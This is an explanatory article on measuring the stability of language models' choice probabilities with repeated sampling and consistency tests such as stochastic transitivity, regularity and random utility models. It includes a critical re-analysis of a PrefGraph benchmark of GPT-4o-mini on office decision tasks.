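# Repeated sampling and temperature: testing whether a language model's preference rankings are stable

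## How repeated answers become choice probabilities

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, then picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. To test whether a model has stable preferences, researchers ask it to choose from many small sets of options, repeat each question many times, and check whether the answers could come from one ranking of the options or from a stable mixture of rankings. Psychologists and economists originally developed this method to study people, who also choose differently on different occasions, and most of the tests that researchers now run on models date from that work.

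### From logits to probabilities

The pieces of text are tokens. As Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, explain, a token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a number, and the model has a fixed vocabulary of them. For each token in the vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

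P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. Only the gaps between logits matter, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps and concentrates probability on the top answer, while a temperature above 1 narrows them and spreads probability more evenly.

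Suppose a prompt offers two options and asks for "1" or "2", and the model gives every other token a negligible probability. At temperature 1, the probability of "1" is 90%, which means odds of 9 to 1 and a logit gap of ln 9, or about 2.20. At temperature 0.7, the gap becomes 2.20 / 0.7 = 3.14, the odds rise to about 23 to 1, and the probability of "1" is about 96%. At temperature 2, the odds fall to 3 to 1, or 75%. At temperature 0.2, they are 59,049 to 1, and an experimenter would almost never see a "2". A distribution like this, with nearly all its probability on one answer, is called peaked. Changing the temperature changes how much more probable "1" is than "2", but "1" remains more probable at every temperature.

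That last point holds for answers of a single token. A model that reasons in writing before it answers samples hundreds of tokens first, and temperature affects each one. The probability of its final answer is a sum over all the texts that could lead to it. Nobody can compute that sum directly, so an experimenter has to estimate it by asking the question repeatedly.

### Menus and choice probabilities

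A menu is the set of options in one question. A choice probability is the probability that the model picks a given option from a given menu, with the prompt and settings fixed. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, point out that such a number can be read either as the share of occasions on which someone has picked the option or as the actual probability behind those picks. With people, we can observe only the share.

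For some models, researchers can read the choice probability directly. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, told models to answer "1" or "2", recorded the probabilities of those two tokens before any answer was sampled, and rescaled them to sum to 1. A single query then replaces repeated sampling and has no sampling error. This method requires access to token probabilities, which some companies do not provide, and it measures the model's choice before any written reasoning. Repeated sampling works with any model, but its results are estimates. With twenty answers per menu, the standard error of a share is about 11 percentage points when the true probability is 50%, and about 7 when it is 90%.

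A mixed menu is one on which repeated samples gave at least two different answers. The share of mixed menus is easy to misread because it depends on the number of samples and the temperature. If a model chooses one of two options with 90% probability at temperature 1, twenty samples will include both answers with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰ − 0.1²⁰, or about 88%. At temperature 0.7, the same logits give a probability of about 57%.

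We also can't tell from a mixed menu why the answers vary. For people, Ok and Tserenjigmid list several possible reasons, which are indifference between the best options, inability to compare them, occasional experimenting with a worse one, mistakes, and changing tastes. They add that a 99 to 1 split could formally come from indifference with a very lopsided tie-breaking habit, though a strict preference with rare slips is the more natural reading.

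### Independent draws

Repeating a question adds evidence only if the earlier answers do not influence the later ones. A person may remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent. In the 1969 experiment that set the pattern for this field, the psychologist Amos Tversky tried to prevent this by spacing out the repetitions. His participants chose between five gambles in all ten possible pairs, twenty times per pair, with decoy questions in between (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011, *Transitivity of Preferences*).

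Another difficulty is that practice can change people's choices. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) gave 308 people in the UK and Germany the same fifteen menus of money lotteries five times, without feedback. At the end, 57.5% chose in line with a single strict ranking, nearly twice as many as at the beginning, and they decided faster. Their early and late answers evidently did not come from one unchanging distribution.

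A language model's weights don't change between conversations, and a new conversation contains nothing from earlier ones. The same prompt with the same settings should therefore produce the same distribution of answers each time, and each answer is a separate draw from it. In practice, the distribution is only nearly the same from draw to draw. Companies update the systems behind their commercial models, which is one reason Song and colleagues left closed models out of their study.

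*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010) counts 2²⁰⁰ possible records for one person who answers all ten pairs of five gambles twenty times each. But if the answers are independent and the probabilities stay fixed, ten numbers describe the whole process, one choice probability per pair. Experimenters need decoys to make independence plausible with human participants, whereas with a model they only have to open a new conversation for each answer.

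Song and colleagues also gave twelve models pairs of gambles, presenting each pair either in its own prompt or after a record of the model's ten most recent choices. The models satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, a consistency condition defined below, in an average of 22.67 of 30 conditions with separate prompts and 11.06 with the record. The order of the earlier questions also affected the results. For Llama 2 13B Base, the number of conditions that fit a mixture of rankings ranged from 0 to 30 depending only on that order. Most of these models became less consistent when they could see their earlier choices, whereas the people in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment became more consistent as they went along.

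### What "stable" can mean

Three different properties are called stability, and a model can have one without the others. One of them, repeat stability, means the model gives the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. Any model whose answer distribution is sharply peaked has it, and lowering the temperature is often enough to produce it.

Answers agree across menus when a single ranking could produce all of them. A model that always picks x over y, y over z and z over x has perfect repeat stability, but its choices don't form a ranking.

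A choice agrees across wordings and orders if it stays the same when the experimenter rephrases or reorders the options. Suppose a model always names the option listed first. If the experimenter lists options alphabetically, the model always picks x over y, y over z and x over z, which is a perfectly consistent ranking. If the experimenter reverses the order, the ranking reverses too. Averaging over both orders, a common remedy, gives a probability of exactly one half for every pair. These probabilities pass the usual tests on pairs, even though the model's choices don't depend on what the options are.

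Real models are less extreme, but the effect is still large. Wasson and colleagues put moral dilemmas to five models, in six blocks each, and swapped the order of the two options. In 26 of the 30 cases, the ranking or the pattern of its violations changed. Phrasing had a smaller effect in Song and colleagues' gambles. Across twenty models, 78% of the cases satisfied weak stochastic transitivity when the prompt expressed the chance of winning as a percentage, and 70% when it used a fraction.

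### One ranking with errors, or several rankings

If answers vary, a consistency test needs an explanation of why they vary. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in their commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, describe two. In the error account, the chooser has one fixed ranking and sometimes answers against it, with an error probability of at most one half on any pair. In the random utility account, the ranking itself varies. The chooser draws a ranking for each choice and applies it without error, so the probability of choosing x over y is the total probability of all rankings that place x above y.

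The random utility account goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who in 1927 described a judgment as a comparison of two fluctuating values, and to H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak, who in 1960 worked with probabilities over whole orderings. In general, a random utility model (RUM) is any probability distribution over strict rankings. Many economists use the name for a much narrower model, in which every option has one fixed score and independent noise disturbs the scores at each choice. A clearer name for this narrower model is "one ranking plus noise". It belongs to both accounts because it has a single underlying ranking and its noise produces a distribution over rankings.

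Regenwetter and colleagues (2011) illustrate the general model with a student who offers his advisor a choice of two meeting places three times a week. She always picks the one closer to her classroom, but she teaches in a different building each day. By distance, the alumni center (A), the library (B) and the coffee shop (C) rank ABC on Monday, BCA on Wednesday and CAB on Friday. Across the three days, she picks A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Her combined choices therefore form a cycle, even though each choice follows that day's ranking.

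A language model fits neither account literally. Sampling an answer that has a 10% probability is not a malfunction, so the word "error" applies only loosely. Fresh conversations share no state, so a ranking used in one cannot carry over to the next menu. The experimenter gets a separate probability distribution for each menu, and a mixture of rankings that reproduces those distributions is a summary of them. Song and colleagues likewise intend their tests to classify the structure of the outputs, not to recover a process inside the model.

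### The consistency conditions

The single-ranking test takes one choice from each menu and treats the chosen option as ranked above every other option on that menu. The choices pass if one strict ranking fits them all, meaning that no chain of these comparisons returns to its starting point. Economists call this condition the strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP). Choosing x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z} violates it. When repeated answers to a menu differ, the experimenter has to pick one to represent them, usually the most frequent, so a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% one. The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how badly a chooser fails. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues (2011), someone ranks 102 options perfectly except for one reversed pair. This creates one three-option cycle if the reversed options are two places apart, but 100 such cycles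 if they are the top and bottom options.

For single choices, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that adding a third option not reverse the choice between the other two. A model that picks x from {x, y} must not pick y from {x, y, z}. For choice probabilities, IIA requires that the ratio of x's probability to y's stay the same when z is added. If a model picks x 60% of the time and y 40% from {x, y}, and picks z half the time once it is added, it must then pick x 30% of the time and y 20%.

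IIA is a demanding condition for a language model. Under the softmax formula, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities within one menu depends only on their two logits. IIA would hold automatically if each option's logit stayed the same whatever else the prompt offered, but the model computes its logits from the entire prompt, so adding an option can change the logits of the existing ones.

A random utility model need not satisfy the ratio form of IIA either. Suppose z is a near copy of x, and the four rankings yxz, yzx, xzy and zxy are equally likely. Then x and y each have probability one half in the menu {x, y}, but in {x, y, z} y still has one half and x has only one quarter.

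Every random utility model satisfies regularity, which means that adding options to a menu never raises the probability of choosing an option already there. This holds because if a ranking puts an option first in a menu, that option stays first when other options are removed. A language model that picks x 40% of the time from {x, y} and 50% of the time from {x, y, z} therefore cannot be drawing from any fixed distribution over rankings. Choice probabilities can satisfy regularity even when no such distribution exists, so the full test involves further inequalities.

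The remaining conditions apply to pairs. Weak stochastic transitivity says that if x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, then x beats z at least half the time. If x beats y 60% of the time and y beats z 70% of the time, the condition holds when x beats z 55% of the time and fails at 45%. Brown and colleagues treat this as the formal expression of one ranking with errors. Strong stochastic transitivity is stricter and requires x to beat z at least as often as the larger of the other two figures, which is 70% here. One ranking plus noise implies it. In an example from Ok and Tserenjigmid's *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023), x, y and z have scores of 20, 19 and 18, and the chooser picks each in proportion to its score. The chooser then picks x over y 51.3% of the time, y over z 51.4% of the time, and x over z, the pair with the widest gap in score, 52.6%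 of the time.

The triangle inequality belongs to the random utility account:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

Suppose 90% of the rankings in a mixture place x above y and 90% place y above z. At most 10% violate each condition, so at least 80% satisfy both and must place x above z. A figure of 70% for x over z is therefore impossible. In general, the share placing x above y plus the share placing y above z, minus the share placing x above z, cannot exceed 1, and here it would be 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. For choices between pairs from a set of up to five options, the random utility account requires only that this inequality hold for every triple in every order. Larger sets must also satisfy other inequalities.

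### Where the two accounts come apart

Wasson and colleagues show with the first and third rows below that weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality are logically independent. A mixture of rankings is therefore not the looser standard, even though a single ranking is a special case of a mixture.

| x over y | y over z | x over z | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality (left-hand side) |
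|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | passes (see below on the tie) | fails (1.5) |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | passes | fails (1.1) |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | fails | passes (0.8) |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | fails | passes (1.0) |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | passes | passes (0.6) |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | fails | fails (1.5) |

If a chooser always picks x over y and y over z, but picks x over z with probability 1/2, no mixture of rankings can explain its choices. Every ranking in the mixture would have to be xyz, so x would always beat z. The error account can explain them if the chooser's ranking is xyz and it makes no errors on the first two pairs but errs half the time on the third.

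The exact tie fails the definition above when it is applied to every labelling of the three options. Because z beats x half the time and x always beats y, z should beat y at least half the time, but it never does. Wasson and colleagues count the case as a pass because they only require some ranking that at least half of the answers follow on each pair. The two versions differ only when a probability is exactly one half. The figures 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 illustrate the same point without a tie.

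The verdicts swap if the model chooses x over y with probability 0.6, y over z with probability 0.6, and x over z with probability 0.4. The majority choices then form a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x), so no single ranking with error rates below one half can explain them. A mixture of rankings can produce these probabilities. If xyz has a probability of 40% and yzx, zxy and zyx have 20% each, x ranks above y in 60% of draws, y above z in 60%, and x above z in 40%.

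Researchers disagree about which condition should be the test of rational choice. Regenwetter and colleagues (2010) recommend abandoning weak stochastic transitivity as a model of individual preference. The advisor violates it even though each of their choices is sensible, and under an error account, somebody who splits almost evenly between two options has an error rate near 50%. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) raise the opposite objection, that random utility models can allow inconsistent behaviour. They describe a politician who tosses a coin every time somebody asks for an opinion, then speaks as a committed republican or a committed socialist depending on the result. This behaviour conforms fully to a random utility model, but few people would call it consistent.

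Both objections have some merit, and they apply to different uses of a model. Someone who needs the same recommendation tomorrow as today can do little with a stable mixture of opposed rankings. But a researcher who wants to know whether varied answers follow any pattern would miss a lot by looking only at majorities.

The disagreement also matters for real data. Ok and Tserenjigmid re-examined 26 participants from Tversky's experiment and a later one by Regenwetter and colleagues, and found four whose choices fit a random utility model but violate weak stochastic transitivity. Brown and colleagues compared several models on another 30 people, each of whom had answered ten pairs of lotteries twenty times. A mixture of rankings best described six people, a single ranking with errors best described eight, and a model that allows intransitive preferences best described seven. For the other nine,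 even 200 answers per person did not give enough evidence to decide.

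## GPT-4o-mini on office decisions: twenty samples for each menu

The developers of PrefGraph, an open-source package for testing whether choices are consistent, collected about 78,750 answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, a page of the package's documentation, reports that the model's single answers usually fit one ranking and that its repeated answers seldom vary. It also reports that the repeated answers fail a random utility test much more often than the single answers fail the single-ranking test, though how much this result means depends on how the random utility test treats small samples.

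### Fifty cases, five prompts, fifteen menus

The benchmark has five tasks that a company might give to an AI system: routing customer-support tickets, handling alerts from computer systems, moderating content, screening job applicants and approving purchases. Each task has five possible actions. When moderating content, for example, the model can approve a post, issue a warning, hide the post, remove it and give the user a strike, or suspend the user and involve the legal team.

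For each task, the developers had GPT-4o-mini write ten case descriptions, which they sorted into clear, binary, ambiguous and adversarial cases. In one clear purchasing case, a department with an approved budget of $500 for the month requests $150 of pre-approved office supplies. For every case, the developers gave the model fifteen menus: all ten pairs of actions and five of the ten possible triples.

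The developers repeated this under five system prompts, which are instructions given before the question. The minimal prompt only states the task. The decision-tree prompt adds if/then rules, the conservative prompt favours escalation, the aggressive prompt favours automation, and the chain-of-thought prompt includes a request for numbered reasoning. Each combination of a case and a prompt is a configuration, and there are 250 configurations.

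The model answered each of the 3,750 resulting questions once at temperature 0, where the system always takes the most probable token, and twenty times at temperature 0.7. Each configuration therefore has 15 answers at temperature 0 and 300 at temperature 0.7. The case description stays the same throughout a configuration, so at temperature 0 any contradiction between the answers to two menus comes from the change of menu.

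### One answer per menu

At temperature 0, the model passed the single-ranking test in 210 of 250 configurations: 92% of those for alerts, 88% for support, 84% for purchasing, 82% for moderation and 74% for job screening. A model choosing at random would pass about once in 2,000 attempts, because ten pairs and five triples allow 2¹⁰ × 3⁵ = 248,832 different sets of answers, and only 120 of them fit a ranking of five actions. But a model that always picked the option listed first could pass every time if the order never changed, and the developers mention no check on the order.

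The developers also counted how often adding a third option reversed the choice between two others, which violates IIA. They found 15 reversals in job screening, 9 in moderation, 8 in purchasing, 3 in support and 2 in alerts. Each task has 250 triples, so at most 6% of the job-screening triples were involved, though the developers call such reversals frequent there. Because the single-ranking test requires all fifteen answers to agree, a few reversals are enough to make a quarter of the configurations fail.

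Any such reversal also fails the single-ranking test, because the pair ranks one option higher and the triple ranks the other higher. But a configuration can fail the test without a reversal. In support, six configurations failed and there were only three reversals, so at least three failures had another cause. One possible cause is a cycle among three actions that the model saw only in pairs, since the menus left out half of the possible triples.

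In one moderation case, the model preferred removing a post to suspending the user, but it chose suspension when the menu also offered approval. Adding suspension to a menu could also make the model prefer removal to approval. The developers attribute these reversals to the model judging severity relative to the most extreme options on the menu, and most of the job-screening reversals to a pull toward the middle option.

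Some moderation failures may not be contradictions. When the menu for a severe case offered only mild actions, the model sometimes refused them all and named a severe action that was not on the menu. The single-ranking test counts this as a violation, though the developers suggest it is better understood as a limit the model will not cross. They do not say how many of these answers there were, but leaving them out could only raise the 82% pass rate.

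Pass rates differ little between the prompts. Averaged over the five tasks, they range from 80% for the minimal prompt to 88% for the aggressive one. The decision tree prompt averages 84%, only two more configurations out of 50 than the minimal prompt, and the conservative prompt averages 82%, only one more, although the developers write that structured prompts like these generally do better than the minimal one.

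### What the share of mixed menus measures

At temperature 0.7, only 8 to 12% of menus were mixed. The developers take this as a sign that the model is confident in its ranking even where its choices contradict each other, and they call the inconsistency "structural". But the share of mixed menus depends as much on the number of samples per menu as on the model's choice probabilities.

If there are two options and the top answer has probability p, the probability that n answers all agree is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. For twenty answers, this is 36% when p is 0.95 and 82% when p is 0.99. The table gives the chance that such a menu gets mixed answers.

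| Probability of the top answer | 5 answers | 20 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 41% | 88% | over 99% |
| 0.95 | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

At the same temperature, GPT-4o-mini would have looked much more decided with five answers per menu instead of twenty, and much less decided with a hundred.

Temperature also affects the chance that a menu is mixed. With single-token answers and two options, a menu that has an 18% chance of being mixed at temperature 0.7 has a 54% chance at temperature 1. The share of mixed menus can therefore be compared between two experiments only if they used the same temperature and number of answers.

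Twenty identical answers also don't rule out a sizeable minority answer. If the model gave its second choice 14% of the time, the chance of not seeing that choice in twenty answers would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. Twenty identical answers therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the other answers have a combined probability below about 14%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 identical answers, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. At 299 answers for each of 3,750 questions, the benchmark would need more than 1.1 million calls to the model.

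Very different models could give mixed answers on about 10% of menus. If a model chose its top answer with probability 0.995 on every menu, just under 10% of menus would be mixed after twenty samples each. The share would also be about 10% if the model were evenly split on one menu in ten and certain about the rest. The number of menus that split 19 to 1, 18 to 2 and so on would distinguish these cases, but the developers report only the share.

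In another version of the page, PrefGraph's developers report that 24% of purchasing menus were mixed under the conservative prompt, the highest figure for any task and prompt. They suggest that decisions about spending authority become more sensitive to temperature when a prompt stresses caution.

### The random utility results

The developers used all twenty answers by testing whether a random utility model could produce the observed shares. Five actions can be ranked in 120 ways. In its general form, the test checks whether these rankings can be given probabilities so that, on every menu, each action's share of the answers equals the total probability of the rankings that place it above the menu's other actions. If no such probabilities exist, the configuration fails.

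The table shows the percentage of configurations that passed each test. The first number in each cell is for the single-ranking test at temperature 0, and the second is for the random utility test at 0.7.

| Task | Minimal | Decision tree | Conservative | Aggressive | Chain of thought | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 90 → 50 | 80 → 30 | 100 → 70 | 80 → 50 | 90 → 70 | 88 → 54 |
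| Alerts | 80 → 70 | 100 → 60 | 90 → 90 | 100 → 70 | 90 → 80 | 92 → 74 |
| Moderation | 90 → 50 | 80 → 60 | 70 → 60 | 90 → 80 | 80 → 50 | 82 → 60 |
| Job screening | 70 → 70 | 60 → 40 | 80 → 60 | 80 → 80 | 80 → 60 | 74 → 62 |
| Purchasing (partial data) | 70 → 67 | 100 → 88 | 70 → 50 | 90 → 38 | 90 → 63 | 84 → 61 |

PrefGraph's developers describe the difference as a drop of 20 to 30 percentage points across most tasks. The drops calculated from their figures are 34 points for support, 23 for purchasing, 22 for moderation, 18 for alerts and 12 for job screening, so only two of the five are in that range. Job screening is the least consistent task on single answers but ranks second on the random utility test.

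The developers conclude that repeated sampling reveals inconsistencies that single answers miss, and in principle it can. No mixture of rankings can produce the choice probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 from the earlier example. If a model had those probabilities, an experimenter who saw only one answer per pair would probably not notice the inconsistency.

The two numbers in each cell differ in temperature and test as well as in the amount of sampling. The other version of the page separates the effects of temperature and test, because there the developers also report the single-ranking test at temperature 0.7, apparently applied to the most frequent answer on each menu. For job screening, the pass rate was 78%, against 74% at temperature 0, and the number of IIA reversals went from 15 to 14. For alerts, the pass rate was 90%, against 92%. Sampling at the higher temperature therefore hardly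 affected the single-ranking results for these two tasks. Moving from that test to the random utility test at the same temperature lowered the pass rate by 16 points in both.

The random utility test also counts minority answers, so the gap must come mainly from them. When every menu is unanimous, the two tests are equivalent, because all the rankings in a mixture must put the same option first on each menu, and any one of them would explain all the choices. A configuration that passes one test and fails the other on the same answers must therefore contain at least one menu with mixed answers. The crucial question is whether the minority answers on those menus contradict every mixture of rankings or only appear to because there are so few of them.

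### How small samples produce false failures

Suppose the true probability of choosing x is 0.95 in both {x, y} and {x, y, z}. Regularity holds, because adding z does not make x more likely. But with twenty answers per menu, the observed shares will usually differ. About 34% of the time, x will have a larger share in the triple than in the pair, and a test that ignores sampling error will record a violation. If adding z lowers x's probability to 0.90, this still happens about 17% of the time.

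Collecting more answers does not solve the problem when the true probabilities are equal. With a hundred answers per menu, exact ties become rarer, and the rate of false violations rises from 34% to 43%. The apparent violations do get smaller, but a test can benefit from that only if it allows for differences that chance would produce.

A configuration can fail this way at many points, because its five triples contain fifteen pairs with two options each, which makes thirty regularity comparisons. A model could follow one ranking in 299 of its 300 answers and depart from it once, by choosing y from {x, y, z} when it usually chooses x. The share of y would then be 5% in the triple and zero in {x, y}, so on these raw shares adding z has raised the probability of choosing y, and the configuration fails. A single departure on a pair usually makes the configuration fail too. If w lies between x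 and y in the ranking, one choice of y over x breaks the triangle inequality, because 1 + 1 − 0.95 = 1.05, which exceeds the limit of 1.

Suppose a model follows one ranking 99% of the time and picks an option from the menu at random the other 1%. This is a random utility model, because picking at random is equivalent to drawing one of the 120 rankings with equal probability. With twenty answers per menu, it would give mixed answers on about 10% of menus, in line with the benchmark's 8 to 12%. Four fifths of its configurations would contain at least one departure from the ranking. On the benchmark's design of ten pairs and five triples, it would fail an exact test on the raw shares in roughly three quarters of configurations, even though its underlying choice probabilities satisfy the condition.

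GPT-4o-mini failed in 38% of configurations, which is considerably less. If the developers used an exact test, the mixed menus were probably concentrated in a minority of configurations. Sampling error alone could still explain the whole drop from the single-ranking results, but real violations could also produce the same pass rates.

The package's documentation describes no allowance for this kind of error. According to PrefGraph's *API*, the software computes a choice probability by dividing the number of times the model chose an option by the number of answers. The function that checks regularity and IIA together accepts only the record of choices, with no setting for sample size or significance. A separate IIA check has a default tolerance of 0.1 however many answers there are, and PrefGraph's *Examples* uses a fixed threshold of 0.05 to look for the effect of an added option. The package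 does allow for such error elsewhere, by calculating a p-value for one of its tests on consumer demand.

PrefGraph's *Under the Hood* and *Stochastic Choice*, which cover the theory, state regularity and IIA as exact relations between probabilities and don't discuss finite samples. The package's download page lists the random utility test for menus as a linear program with a yes-or-no result. Such a program checks whether any assignment of probabilities to the rankings matches the shares exactly.

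It is also unclear which function produced the benchmark's pass rates. The developers' outline of their procedure lists only the single-ranking test and the IIA comparison. If they used the function that combines regularity with IIA, the condition was even stricter, because a mixture of rankings can satisfy regularity but violate the ratio form of IIA. The results would then provide little evidence about random utility models in general.

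Anyone could check this with a form of bootstrap test, because the developers include all the case descriptions and answers with the software. For each configuration, an analyst would find the mixture of rankings that comes closest to the observed shares, use it to simulate twenty answers per menu many times, and count how often the simulated shares fit a mixture of rankings as poorly as the real ones do. The test would remove most of the false failures, but with so few answers it would also miss many real violations. Suppose adding an option raises another option's probability from 40% to 50%. Detecting this four times out of five, at the usual 5% rate of false alarms, would take about 300 answers per menu. Twenty answers are enough only for much larger effects, such as a rise from 30% to 70%.

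### Small cells and missing data

Each combination of task and prompt was tested on only ten case descriptions, so one case changes a pass rate by 10 percentage points. If the ten cases are a random sample of possible ones, 8 passes out of 10 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. The best prompt for a given task could easily have scored highest by chance. Pass rates for a whole task are somewhat more reliable, but the 50 configurations behind each rate are not independent, because they use the same ten cases five times each.

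The benchmark's most surprising result has the same weakness. In moderation, the model passed the random utility test on 13% of clear cases and 90% of adversarial ones, and the developers describe the clear cases as paradoxically less stable. The published percentages are consistent with three clear cases and two adversarial ones per task. If so, the 13% is 2 of 15 configurations, all from three case descriptions. On those three cases, the model passed the single-ranking test in 9 of 15 configurations at temperature 0 and 7 of 15 at temperature 0.7, so some of the difficulty appears on that test too. But three descriptions are too few to show that clear cases are harder in general.

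The developers had only partial purchasing data at temperature 0.7. Their percentages are consistent with 41 of the 50 configurations being complete, 40 of them from the clear, binary and ambiguous cases. If so, the reported 100% pass rate on adversarial purchasing cases comes from a single configuration. The developers also write that only 150 of the 250 configurations had enough data for the single-ranking analysis. This is hard to reconcile with their results table, where the percentages for each task fit a full set of 50.

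All of this comes from software documentation, which has not been peer reviewed. The developers acknowledge that they tested only one model, on synthetic cases with at most three actions per menu, and that a model which always made the same wrong decision would pass every test.

GPT-4o-mini is also well behind current models. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites 2023 work by Hagendorff and colleagues, who found that later generations of language models departed less from rational choice. Newer models may therefore do better on these tasks, but the benchmark has no results for them.

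The developers collected no human answers either, and write that they cannot judge the model's pass rates without them. The closest human figure comes from Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, which also used fifteen menus. By the end of it, 57.5% of participants made choices that fit a single strict ranking, compared with 84% of GPT-4o-mini's configurations. But those participants were choosing between money lotteries, where two options can be almost equally attractive, while many of the office cases have one obviously suitable action. A fair comparison would need people to work through the same tickets, alerts and applications.

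## Identical answers, contradictory ranking: what peaked distributions hide

One job applicant in PrefGraph's benchmark has built data pipelines in Python for five years and once led a project that cut processing delays by 40%, but has no computer science degree. GPT-4o-mini screened this applicant under the decision-tree prompt. It chose a phone screen over putting the application on hold when those were the only two options, but chose the hold when it could also reject the applicant.

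PrefGraph attributes this reversal to the compromise effect, a tendency to favour an option that lies between two extremes. Somebody might buy a small coffee when a café offers small and medium, but a medium once it adds a large. In the hiring case, the hold is the less favourable of the two original options, and adding rejection puts it in the middle. Job screening under the decision-tree prompt produced six reversals, more than any other combination of task and prompt in the benchmark.

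The reversal may not be a mistake, because an employer who lists rejection as a possible action might have stricter standards than one who doesn't. But no single ranking of the actions can produce both answers, and repeating either question may not reveal this. The developers report one answer for each menu, but not how the twenty repeats divided. If the model chose the phone screen from the pair and the hold from the triple with probability 0.99 each, all forty repeats would match those answers 67% of the time. Looking at either menu alone would make the model's preference seem stable, but asking each question once would show the reversal 98% of the time.

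### A cycle with no mixed menus

Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 0.99, and is asked about each pair twenty times. The chance that all twenty answers about one pair agree is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. The chance that none of the three pairs gets mixed answers is 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%.

The cycle is nevertheless almost as strong as possible. A ranking can satisfy at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three probabilities add up to at most 2 under any mixture of rankings. Here they add up to 2.97 out of a possible 3.

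This comparison is the triangle inequality in another form, and a special case of the axiom of revealed stochastic preference. The axiom requires that, for any list of menus and answers, repeats included, the probabilities of the answers add up to no more than the largest number of those answers that a single ranking would give. Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter showed that choice probabilities fit some mixture of rankings exactly when they satisfy this axiom, and Stoye (2018) gives a one-paragraph proof in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*.

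A much less decided model can be more consistent. If a model picks A over B, B over C and A over C with probability 0.8 each, about 99% of its menus will be mixed after twenty answers to each. A mixture of rankings can still reproduce its choices, and its majority answers follow the ranking ABC. Measuring consistency by the share of mixed menus would therefore put these two models in the wrong order.

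An experimenter has to ask about all three pairs to find the cycle. Asking once per pair reveals it 97% of the time, whereas asking about A and B a thousand times would only give a more precise estimate of how often the model picks A over B.

### The random utility test when answers do not vary

Each ranking of three options fixes the answers to all three pairs. In the table, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

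| Ranking | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ACB | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BAC | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| BCA | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| CAB | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CBA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways. The two combinations missing from the table, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), are the two possible cycles. Stoye explains that a random utility model can produce any weighted average of rows like those in the table, and nothing else. Geometrically, these averages fill a solid shape, and *Random ordering models and flow polytopes* notes that each corner of the shape corresponds to exactly one ranking.

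The table shows why the random utility test and the single-ranking test agree when every menu is unmixed. All the observed shares are then 0 or 1. A weighted average of zeros and ones equals 1 only if every row with positive weight has a 1 in that position, and equals 0 only if every such row has a 0. Each ranking in the mixture must therefore match all the observed choices. This holds for any number of options, any menu size, and any number of repetitions.

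A similar argument applies when only a few answers vary. Suppose a mixture of rankings reproduces the answer shares on fifteen menus. On each menu, the rankings that disagree with the most frequent answer have a total weight equal to the share of the other answers. If these minority shares add up to less than 1 across the menus, at least one ranking in the mixture must agree with the most frequent answer on every menu. With twenty answers per menu, this condition holds for any configuration with fewer than 20 minority answers among its 300. Such a configuration can therefore pass the random utility test only if its most frequent answers pass the single-ranking test.

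This explains part of the pattern in the benchmark. With 8 to 12% of menus mixed, a configuration has between one and two mixed menus on average, so most configurations probably have fewer than 20 minority answers. For these, the random utility test was at least as strict as the single-ranking test, so it was likely to have a lower pass rate whatever the minority answers meant.

### Whether the inconsistency is structural

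PrefGraph's developers call the model's inconsistency structural, and random sampling indeed cannot explain the failures at temperature 0. But the share of mixed menus doesn't establish that the model has firm preferences that contradict each other, which the word "structural" suggests.

A single answer at temperature 0 doesn't show whether the top option had a probability of 99% or 51%. Suppose that, given only two options, the model would choose the phone screen 52% of the time and the hold 48%. Adding rejection as a third option might change this to 48% for the phone screen, 50% for the hold and 2% for rejection. The answer at temperature 0 would switch from the phone screen to the hold, although the hold's probability had risen by only two points.

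Every contradictory menu could be nearly tied even though few menus were mixed overall, because contradictions involve so few menus. The benchmark includes every pair of actions, so any configuration that fails the single-ranking test must contain either a cycle of three pairs or a pair that conflicts with a triple. The 40 failures could therefore come from no more than 120 of the 3,750 menus, or about 3%. Between 300 and 450 menus were mixed, which is enough to include all the contradictory ones.

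The number of reversals in job screening barely changed between the two temperatures, which is some evidence against near ties. If the same configurations failed both times, near ties would be an unlikely explanation, but the developers don't report whether that happened. Anyone with the benchmark's data could check how the twenty answers divided on the menus that contradict each other. Splits of 20 to 0 would support the developers' conclusion, but splits of 11 to 9 would not.

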